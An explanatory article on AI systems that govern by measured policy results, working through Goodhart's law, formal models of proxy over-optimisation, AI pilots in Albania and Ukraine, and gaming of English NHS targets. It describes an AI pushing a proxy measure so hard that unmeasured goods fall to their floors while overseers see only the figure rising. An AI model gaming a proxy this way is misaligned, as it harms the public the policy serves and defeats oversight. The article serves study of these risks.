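# AI that governs by results: Goodhart's law and the measurement of policy outcomes

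## What it means for an AI to govern by results

Governing by results means judging public decisions by measured outcomes, such as employment, reported crime or hospital waiting times, and using those measurements to change later decisions. Governments have long judged human officials and contractors this way. An artificial intelligence (AI) system governs by results when it makes or steers such decisions and the measured outcomes then influence the system itself, for instance because its developers train it on them or a ministry uses them to decide whether to renew its licence. No government appears to run a system of this kind in full.

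The goal of a decision is what the government hopes to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The measure, or proxy, is the observable figure that stands in for the goal, and the two are rarely the same. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control what it describes. An AI that searches hard for decisions that score well may therefore make the measure a worse guide to the goal, and the published figures can keep improving as this happens.

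### The feedback loop

In this example, an AI divides an imaginary region's yearly employment budget among programmes for people out of work: help with job applications, vocational training, wage subsidies, and support for people in poor health. The goal is lasting, decent work. Nobody can observe that quickly, so the region measures the share of participants who are in work 13 weeks after leaving a programme. All the figures are invented. The AI repeats the following cycle.

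1. The AI makes a decision. It moves part of next year's money from vocational training to job-search help.
2. The world changes. Some courses close, advisers see more people, and some of those people find jobs. Local employers also expand or shut for reasons of their own.
3. An office records a figure. It checks payroll data 13 weeks after each participant leaves and counts those who have a job.
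4. An analyst, or the AI, estimates the effect of the decision, which is the difference between the outcome (the state of the world afterwards, whatever caused it) and what would have happened without the decision.
5. Somebody judges what that effect is worth, given its cost, who gained and how long the gain will last.
6. The AI's developers or overseers adjust it, or it adjusts its own choices, and the next budget follows.

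Which programme ranks higher can depend on where in this sequence the region takes its number. Suppose that 58 of every 100 people who leave job-search help are in work at 13 weeks, against 49 of every 100 who leave vocational training. Job-search help is ahead on this measure. But if 52 of the job-seekers and 37 of the trainees would have found work anyway, job-search help has put 6 extra people in work and training 12, so training is ahead. If job-search help costs €2,000 a person and training €6,000, each extra person in work costs about €33,000 through job-search help and €50,000 through training, which puts job-search help ahead again. And if the extra jobs last one year after job-search help and four years after training, a year of extra work costs about €33,000 through job-search help and €12,500 through training, so training is ahead. An AI that receives only the 13-week share can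 make only the first of these comparisons.

### Four ways in which results act on the AI

Results can serve as the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the system makes a choice and receives a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. This produces a decision rule, a mapping from situations to choices. If the reward is the 13-week share, the system learns to choose whatever raised that share in training, and it continues to do so afterwards even if no instruction mentions the measure. Training requires a great many scored decisions, but a region produces only one budget a year. Developers would therefore have to pool records from many regions or build a simulator, and any errors in the records or simulator would also affect the reward.

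An official can give an AI a target in its instructions, without training it on results. For example, the official can ask a language model, a system that produces text and plans from written requests, to divide the budget so as to maximise the share of people in work at 13 weeks, and the model can start that afternoon. How strongly the target affects the system's choices depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how widely and how hard the system searches for choices that score well. Comparing three million draft budgets in a simulator exerts far more pressure than comparing three drafts.

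The AI may also just read past results before it decides. Its instructions could state the real goal, lasting and decent work, without mentioning the 13 weeks. But if every evaluation in its files reports only the 13-week share, it has no other evidence for ranking the programmes, and its budgets will probably follow that measure anyway.

People may also keep, replace or extend the AI according to its results. Suppose ten regions license ten different systems and every year drop the three with the lowest 13-week shares. Even if no developer has trained a system on that measure and no official has set it as a target, the systems that remain after a few rounds will be those whose choices score well on it, for good reasons or bad.

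These routes can operate together, which makes it harder to reduce the AI's dependence on the measure. Deleting a target from the instructions doesn't change a decision rule the AI learned in training, and even after the AI is retrained, a ministry may still use the same figure to decide whether to renew the contract.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Writers often quote three different sentences as though they were one law. Goodhart's own comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A central bank might notice that the money supply and spending move together, and try to steer spending through the money supply. Banks and borrowers then adapt, and the old relationship fails, even if nobody cheats. In the employment example, the regularity might be that most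 people in work at 13 weeks are still in work two years later. That could be true of today's programmes but stop being true of the programmes an AI picks for their share of people in work at 13 weeks.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote on research methods, was more concerned with institutions. He argued in the 1970s that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator attracts "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Versions of his law date from 1969, before Goodhart's paper. Campbell adds to Goodhart's law that the problem grows as people rely more on the indicator, and that it damages the process being measured as well as the measure. He gave the example of school tests, which can be useful indicators under normal teaching. Once scores become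 the purpose of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin's 1996 book chapter on accountability, which discussed the law. Her version applies the idea beyond economics to any organisation that sets targets. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to get one.

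Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but somewhat less accurate. It omits his "tend to", although a 13-week share that has become a target still carries some information about a programme, even if that information is reduced or less reliable. The word "target" is also too narrow for AI, because a figure can shape a system through training or selection without anyone declaring it a target. Goodhart's "pressure" covers those cases, but it also covers several distinct mechanisms, some of which operate on accurate figures while others corrupt the figures themselves.

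### Chess, programming and policy

A chess program can play millions of short games against itself. Its developers don't need a proxy for winning, because the rules determine who won each game. The program can also return to a position, change one move and play on, which lets its developers see how that move affected the result.

Results are a little harder to check in programming. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, rejects malformed code in seconds, and unit tests check whether each piece of a program gives the expected output. Tests are proxies for correctness, since faulty code can pass them, but a programmer who notices the fault can write a better test and run it within minutes.

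In *ACCount's Shortform*, a brief pseudonymous note on the forum LessWrong, ACCount (2025) argues that policy-making, unlike programming, has no compiler or unit tests to supply a ground truth, and that human feedback is a risky substitute because experts disagree so strongly. ACCount offers no data, but there is some in the history of human government.

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), an article by a former government insider who favours the use of AI, gives a British example. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community. It gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies on contracts that tied payment to reoffending results. Gilbert writes that reoffending data take two years to arrive and that nobody can attribute them to a particular provider. When the figures came in, the share of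 offenders who reoffended had fallen slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender had risen by 22%, which more than cancelled the improvement. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. No AI was involved, and we cannot tell whether the payment model caused these results, because the ministry also rushed the reform and ran no pilot. But an AI rewarded on the same figures would have had to wait two years for them, and they could not have shown which of its choices had worked.

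Much of the measure's appeal is that thirteen weeks is comparatively quick, but it is still slow for a yearly budget. A participant who leaves a programme in December reaches the 13-week mark in March, after the AI has divided the new year's money.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The most conspicuous claim comes from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI avatar, Diella, in September 2025 as the minister in charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods, services and works. The ministerial title has little legal substance. Kayser-Bril's article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, cites a decree of 19 September 2025 under which Rama himself "assumes responsibility" for the virtual ministry's functioning. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making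 role, and quoted a lawyer who said an AI minister has no basis in the constitution. There was already reason for caution about such announcements, because Romania had introduced an AI "councillor" called Ion in 2023 with a live dialogue that, according to Kayser-Bril, turned out to be staged.

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, and still does that job. According to a video message in the avatar's voice (24 Ore, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), the current version handles about 20,000 interactions a day with citizens who need a document or a service. Procurement is its next task. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who led the work on Diella, said the plan is for the AI to draft the terms of a tender, propose the criteria that bidders must meet and estimate the maximum price.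 He said the human who accepts its suggestions would remain responsible. In a speech on the Albanian Government's website, Rama also leaves the final decision to "the competent commission", but adds that a very high percentage of the workflow will no longer involve people.

Most of this has yet to be built. At a later press conference, also on the Albanian Government's site, Rama said that experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and construction could now start. On 17 November 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin që do të ketë*, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing and announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that work on the new system was only beginning.

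A commission that knows a tender only through material that Diella has gathered and sorted still makes the formal decision, but it may lose much of the actual choice. Kayser-Bril worries that someone could tamper with the code or the training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. Rama answers that every step will be traceable and that anyone with a complaint can go through the process by hand. That safeguard depends on the people who run the system, and in that respect the start has been poor. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors had put the head and deputy head of the agency behind Diella under house arrest, in a case whose allegations include rigged tenders. The investigation was still open when the article was published.

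Rama already defends Albanian procurement by its results. At the press conference he said that 23.5% of contracts in Albania had a single bidder, against an average of 32.3% in the European Union, and that Albania had 3.7 bidders per procedure, against 3.2. Both figures measure competition, which is a proxy for value for money. He did not propose to train or judge Diella on them, but a government that wanted to do so would have figures like these readily available.

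Gilbert presents AI as a tool for people who make policy. In the British process she describes, ministers, their advisers and civil servants make the decisions. More than once she watched four men in Downing Street produce a policy overnight, with pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. She also writes that officials sometimes choose long horizons and diluted effects so that no measurable outcome can embarrass them later. This is an argument for governing by results, with or without AI, because officials who avoid having their policies measured also avoid having to correct them.

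Ukraine has come closest to using AI on policy itself. In Minfin's *ШІ допомагає аналізувати робочі проєкти та ініціативи Кабміну* (2026), its acting minister of digital transformation, Oleksandr Borniakov, described a trial in which an AI automatically reviews government decisions and fills in a table of who gains from each one and whether the effect on citizens and on business will be positive, neutral or negative. He said nobody can rely on the output yet, but he expects the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to eventually receive such a brief on every government decision and bill. The ministry's principle, according to 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок*, is that a human always remains in the chain and makes the final decision.

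Ukraine's tables are forecasts. They would become part of a feedback loop only if someone later compared them with what had happened and adjusted the AI or its instructions. One obstacle is slow official data. Borniakov complained that a request for statistics used to take two weeks to answer, by which time nobody needed the figures.

The same article in 24tv.ua describes a more ambitious use that is still only an idea. Officials could ask an AI to draft a state budget that delivers economic growth of 2%, preserves military spending and leaves room to raise soldiers' pay. The spending and the pay are lines in the budget, so anyone can check them as soon as the draft appears. The growth rate is a target written into the instructions, like those described above. Statisticians could report it only after the budget year ended, and in a country at war it would depend on much besides the budget.

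## How selecting on a measure separates it from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The imaginary region and its employment budget can illustrate all four.

### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. A programme's 13-week share reflects its real effect and some luck, such as a factory opening nearby. When the region picks the programme with the highest share, it tends to pick one with both a good effect and good luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four, because every inexact measure has this problem.

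Extremal failure occurs when the search reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Suppose the region's programmes have always had 13-week shares between 40% and 60%, and within that range those with higher shares also had more people in work two years later. An AI then finds a programme with a 95% share, which sends everybody to warehouses that hire for a 14-week season. The old relationship was real, but the records contained no programme like this one. The failure can also occur when the relationship stays the same but the analysts have simplified it. A straight line may describe the benefit of two to ten hours of training a week quite well and still mislead an AI that schedules sixty.

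Both of these can happen when a government only picks from a list, whereas causal failure happens when it intervenes. The region's records might show that people who attend every meeting with their adviser are more likely to find lasting work, because motivated people do both. If an AI makes attendance compulsory, attendance rises but motivation doesn't change. Better knowledge doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one place changes the wind, so the model no longer holds there.

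Adversarial failure occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own aims. If the region pays training companies by the 13-week share, a company can enrol people who were about to find work anyway, or pay employers to keep them until the 14th week. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, which they treat as doubtful history, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Even without payment, anyone who knows which figure the region will use can arrange for a favoured project to score well on it.

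The four often occur together, but they need different fixes. A larger survey reduces the effect of luck on a programme's score, but it doesn't solve the problem of compulsory meetings, because the attendance figure was already accurate.

### The best-looking of 20 programmes

Regressional failure is simple to calculate. Suppose the region tries 20 programmes and scores each by the number of extra people in lasting work per 100 participants, compared with the average programme. Each score is the programme's true effect plus an error. True effects have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2. Both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the errors are independent of the true effects.

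True effects have a variance of 1 and measurement errors a variance of 4. Because the two are independent, their variances add, so the scores have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring programme is expected to score about 4.2 above the mean. But true effects supply only one-fifth of the variance in the scores, and with bell curves a programme's expected true lead over the average is the same fraction of its measured lead. The top-scoring programme's expected true effect is therefore only about 0.8 above the mean.

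Searching more programmes finds a better one, but its score also overstates its benefit by more. The best-scoring of 1,000 programmes scores about 7.2 and delivers about 1.4, while the best-scoring of a million scores about 10.9 and delivers about 2.2. The gap between score and benefit grows from 3.3 with 20 programmes to 5.8 with 1,000 and 8.7 with a million. Each winner is still better than the last, so regressional failure alone is no reason to stop searching, but it may be a reason to spend the money on measurement instead. If the region halves the standard deviation of the error, the best-scoring of only 20 programmes delivers about 1.3, nearly as much as the best-scoring of 1,000 on the cruder measure.

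Picking at random would deliver 0 on average, so the winner is an improvement even though it delivers less than its score. The region loses out only when somebody takes the score at face value. Suppose the region already runs a programme that long experience has shown to be worth 2. An AI that compares that 2 with the new programme's score of 4.2 will replace the old programme, and the region will be about 1.2 worse off. An AI that first multiplied the new programme's score by one-fifth would keep the old one, but it would have to know how large the errors usually are.

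### Light and heavy tails

These results depend on the bell curve, especially its tails, the parts of a distribution far from the average. Adult height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has heavy tails, since a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. Two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall, but if their wealth adds up to a billion euros, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that a large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities most likely comes from one extreme value. A programme's score is the sum of its true effect and an error, so if both are heavy-tailed, the extreme value behind a high score may be the error.

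Suppose half of a large set of programmes are good, with a true effect of 1, and half are poor, with a true effect of 0. The region keeps only those that score above a certain bar. If the bar is 5, a good programme needs an error above 4 to clear it, and a poor one needs an error above 5. The table shows how many good programmes clear the bar for each poor one that does.

| Type of error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 10 |
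|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 7 | 110 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential (in between) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (heavy tail) | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The normal errors here have a standard deviation of 1. Exponential errors become 2.7 times rarer with every additional point, whereas power-law errors become 5.7 times rarer with every doubling in size, so a power-law error of 10 is only slightly rarer than one of 9. A higher bar therefore separates good programmes from poor ones better when errors are normal, no better when they are exponential, and worse when they follow a power law. With power-law errors, good and poor programmes pass a high enough bar in almost equal numbers.

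El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several pairs of distributions. In their model, too, the measure is the goal plus an error, and selection keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless but does no damage. When the errors follow a power law, the goal rises and then falls back to the average it would have had with no selection. Measure and goal also become negatively correlated among the top scorers, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. A poor programme needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and with a power law the programmes that need larger errors also tend to exceed it by more, so some of the highest scores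 belong to poor programmes.

Heavy-tailed errors do less damage if the goal also has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores. This could apply to policy if a few programmes were far better than the rest and the errors were modest by comparison.

How much selection is too much also varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for power-law errors and a goal between 0 and 1. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing from less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule rests on an approximation for very small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is not very reliable. In a case where the goal also had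 a power-law tail, though a thinner one, the strong effect appeared only when selection kept fewer than about one candidate in four million. An AI that scores millions of draft budgets in a simulator could select that hard, but a ministry that compares 20 programmes could not.

The damage in all these cases is limited because the errors are independent of the goal. A better programme is always at least as likely to clear the bar as a worse one, so the programmes that clear it can't be worse on average than the whole field. Selecting too hard therefore loses earlier gains but leaves the region no worse off, on average, than choosing at random would, however heavy the tail of the errors.

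### When the error depends on the goal

Independence between the error and the effect is a strong assumption, and the region's figures violate it because the error is larger for job-search help, which has the smaller effect. Many participants would have found work anyway, so if the region reads the 13-week share as an effect, it overstates the effect of job-search help by 52 percentage points and that of vocational training by 37.

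Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They begin with the case where both follow bell curves. The correlation between measure and goal then fades among the top scorers, but the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, a result they call a benign Goodhart's law. Their formula for the share of a high score that reflects the goal is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For the 20 programmes, a is 1, b is 4 and c is 0, so the share is one-fifth.

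The word "benign" applies only when the goal varies more than the error, which isn't true of the 20 programmes. This makes no difference if the errors are independent, but suppose that programmes with small effects tend to have errors that raise their scores, so that c is −1.5. The formula now gives −1/4. The best-looking of 20 programmes scores about 2.6 and delivers about 0.7 less than the average programme, and the best-looking of 1,000 delivers about 1.1 less. The region would do better by choosing at random, even though nothing in the example has a heavy tail.

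When effects and errors follow bell curves, selection becomes harmful if the correlation between them is below −(the standard deviation of the effects divided by that of the errors). That threshold is −0.5 in this example, and it would be −0.25 if the errors were twice as large. With a noisier measure, a weaker negative correlation is therefore enough to make selection harmful.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Hard selection on the measure then drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail can't be the only thing that matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a more extreme case, in which the error's tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse, and the average goal falls without limit as selection gets harder.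 The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so an analyst who made the usual checks of mean and variance would find nothing wrong.

Both examples are mathematical constructions, and neither pair of researchers claims that theirs describes real policy errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, however, simulate one way such errors might arise. A system recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever that user has already seen. The designers choose the system's settings using a forecast of the user's satisfaction, but the forecast gives the user's original tastes ten times their real weight. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, forecast and true satisfaction were strongly correlated, at 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest forecast, 61,099, produced a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting would have produced 56,539.

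El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this only suggestive. Still, a developer who trained the region's AI in a simulated labour market could easily make a similar mistake by underestimating how much employers adapt to a subsidy.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also be perfectly accurate about one part of the goal and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person gives an AI an incomplete objective. The state of the world consists of several features, and an increase in any of them serves the goal better. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one feature means less of another. The measure covers only some of the features, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

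Their first theorem is that if the AI keeps improving the measure until the process settles, every feature outside the measure ends at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled with some unmeasured feature above its minimum. The AI could lower that feature a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The measure would go up, so the process can't have settled. In the employment budget, support for people in poor health costs money and rarely puts anyone in work within 13 weeks. An AI that maximised the 13-week share would keep moving money out of that support until only the legal minimum remained.

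Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the goal is their sum. The best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. Suppose the measure includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero. Maximising it would put those two at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. When the researchers maximised the measure step by step, the goal improved at first, levelled off and then fell quickly.

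Letting the unmeasured features hit their floors isn't always bad, since the gains elsewhere might be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, compactness, which requires that no feature can rise or fall without limit among the states that resources allow and that reach a given level of the goal. They prove that this condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete measure can push the goal as low as one likes, provided the floor of an unmeasured feature is low enough.

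In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below 0. The goal is x + y, and the measure is x alone. For the region, x might stand for the number of people in work and y for job quality. A state is attainable only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each additional point of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the point before. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An AI that maximises x ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, because 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2^0 is 1.

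Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. Maximising the measure lowers the goal from 6 to about 4.25 when the start is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 when the start is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximising the measure leaves anyone worse off. The loss would be certain if y could fall far enough below zero, but it can't. Neth objects that a theorem about what would happen with lower floors doesn't explain failures under the actual floors.

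Even when the AI starts from (2, 2), the goal can fall along the way. If the AI first uses up the idle resources, it reaches (4, 2), where the goal is 6. It then gives up 2 points of y to gain the last 0.25 of x. The measure rises throughout, so an overseer who saw only x would have no reason to step in.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much, because it fails for any goal that has a worst possible level, however sensible the goal. For example, he replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of it that always lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the AI still ends in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

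He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state has at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximising the measure then misses the best result, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the measure then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4, because the best state with y at 0 is worth about 4.25.

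Actual Balance is also easier to apply to policy, because it needs only a ranking of states, without a scale of value. Officials who cannot put a number on decent work can still ask whether the region would be worse off than today if support for people in poor health fell to the legal minimum, however many other people found jobs. If they are confident that it would, Actual Balance holds. A higher legal minimum can change the answer. If the law in Neth's example kept y at 2.5 or above, an AI that started from (3, 3) and maximised x would finish with a goal value of about 6.3, slightly better than before.

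### Is harmful over-optimisation the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under continued optimisation a strong Goodhart's law, where further gains on the measure harm the goal, is a "plausible default". They reason that nobody can write down everything people want, and that training never matches even the written objective exactly, so some error always remains. Further optimisation stays useful if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, but they think this is unlikely because the error can grow along every dimension the objective leaves open. Nobody can tell beforehand when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they call for a limit on it. They write about general-purpose AI rather than policy, and they acknowledge that the results about tails hold only for particular families of distributions.

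The weak step is assuming that an unknown tail is heavy. The little direct evidence available suggests light tails, at least in AI training. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, and one test was ambiguous. They add that future sources of reward may be different and that real errors are probably not independent of the goal. Whether policy measures have heavy tails is an open question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications among the work still to do.

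In any case, as shown above, even the heaviest-tailed errors leave the region no worse off than random choice if they are independent of the goal. For a worse result, the errors must depend on the goal, or the measure must omit something that competes for the same resources. Maier and colleagues make a good point about open dimensions, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports it better than the theorems on tails that Maier and colleagues cite.

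*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information. The paper also proves that, with any amount of information about the goal, some measure improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Harm is therefore the default only for an agent that can search very widely and act on what it finds.

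The region meets some of these assumptions but not others. Its budget is fixed, so spending more on one programme means spending less on another, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The 13-week share leaves out pay, job quality and everything after week 13. The errors in the share also depend on the programme, because some programmes attract people who would have found work anyway. The pessimistic results apply fairly directly on these points.

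Extreme errors are less of a worry with this measure. A share can't exceed 100%, so no programme can rank first because of an error a thousand times the usual size, and luck tends to average out over several hundred participants. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophe they describe. The region would lose that protection if it switched to jobs per million euros. A tiny scheme that charged most of its costs to another department's budget could then score a hundred times higher than any programme that reported its full costs.

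The theorems about omitted features also show where a process ends but not how long it takes. Neth's model leaves out other causes of change and the reactions of other people. In a real region, elections, recessions or courts may interrupt the AI long before the unmeasured services fall to their minimum levels. An AI that revises one budget a year might take decades to reach that point, but one that runs the whole process in a simulator could reach it in an afternoon and propose the result as next year's budget.

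## How official figures change when decisions depend on them

The calculations so far have mostly taken the errors in a measure as given. But people produce official figures, and when their pay, jobs or budgets depend on a figure, they have a reason to change what they do or what they record. Staff may focus on whatever the figure counts, or take on the easiest cases. Results may bunch just inside a threshold. People may also alter records, change a definition or collect the data differently. In each case the figure can improve while the goal does not. The evidence comes from human governments, and in one of the best-documented cases the targets also brought real improvements.

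### Effort moves to what is counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of misplaced effort. It models an employer who hires somebody to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper shows that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

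An adviser in the imaginary region's job centre has a similar problem. The 13-week share measures how many people she places in any job at all, but nothing measures how well the jobs suit them. Placing people and finding suitable work are equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work, up to a limit, so for a fixed wage she will happily work 30 hours a week and divide them between the two tasks as the region asks. If the value of her week is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, the region asks for 15 hours on each, and the value is 225. The region then offers a bonus for each person in work at 13 weeks. She moves all her hours to placement, because only those hours earn her the bonus. Even if she works 40 hours instead of 30, the value of her week falls to 0. A tiny bonus would have the same effect, so the best contract pays a fixed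 wage and no bonus.

This result is extreme because the two tasks compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one is indispensable. If the worker still does some of each task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work is

(B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. R is zero if measurement is exact, and grows with measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk. If measurement is exact, with B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and k = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ rises to 20, the best bonus is 0, because the unmeasured work the worker drops is worth as much as the extra measured work. If doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the best bonus is above 10.

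Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer can do better by giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak incentives. An AI doesn't tire or need a bonus, but the region's fixed budget limits it as the working week limits the adviser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a similar constraint.

Measurement can also drive out work whose results are uncertain. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, Eckhouse (2020) models a police officer who can shirk, make minor arrests or begin a long investigation that may come to nothing. A supervisor sometimes checks and penalises anyone who has nothing to show, but cannot tell a stalled investigation from shirking.

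Suppose, using invented numbers, that shirking is worth 7 to the officer, an investigation 6 and minor arrests 4. The penalty is 10, and half of all investigations succeed. If nobody checks, the officer shirks. If the supervisor checks 30% of the time, shirking is worth 4 and an investigation 4.5, so the officer investigates. At 50%, shirking is worth 2 and an investigation 3.5, so the officer makes minor arrests, which are still worth 4. Some monitoring improves the officer's work, but more monitoring makes it worse, even though the officer prefers investigations to arrests throughout.

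### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published a yearly star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) organisation, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score. Managers with poor scores faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror" and examined its results up to 2004.

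The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though attendance had risen. The National Audit Office found that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% before star ratings were introduced. Within a year after the target began to count towards the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

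Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they are a useful comparison with England. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and waits in these countries had generally not improved.

Some of the reported improvement in English ambulance response times did not happen. An official inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. The number of responses normally falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute, but some records had a spike at eight minutes, presumably because staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine. Services also had discretion over which calls counted, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

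Hospitals found ways to meet the four-hour limit without altering any records. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the department was measuring performance. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

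In the most serious case of harm that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this was probably an underestimate.

There is less evidence that providers chose easier cases. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal reports that surgeons avoided high-risk patients once death rates became public. The typical death rate is about 2%, so one extra death changes a surgeon's yearly figure considerably. The problem is much older in employment services. Eckhouse cites the sociologist Peter Blau, who found that counsellors turned to easier clients when supervisors monitored their placement rates. Performance standards for American job training later raised the same concern.

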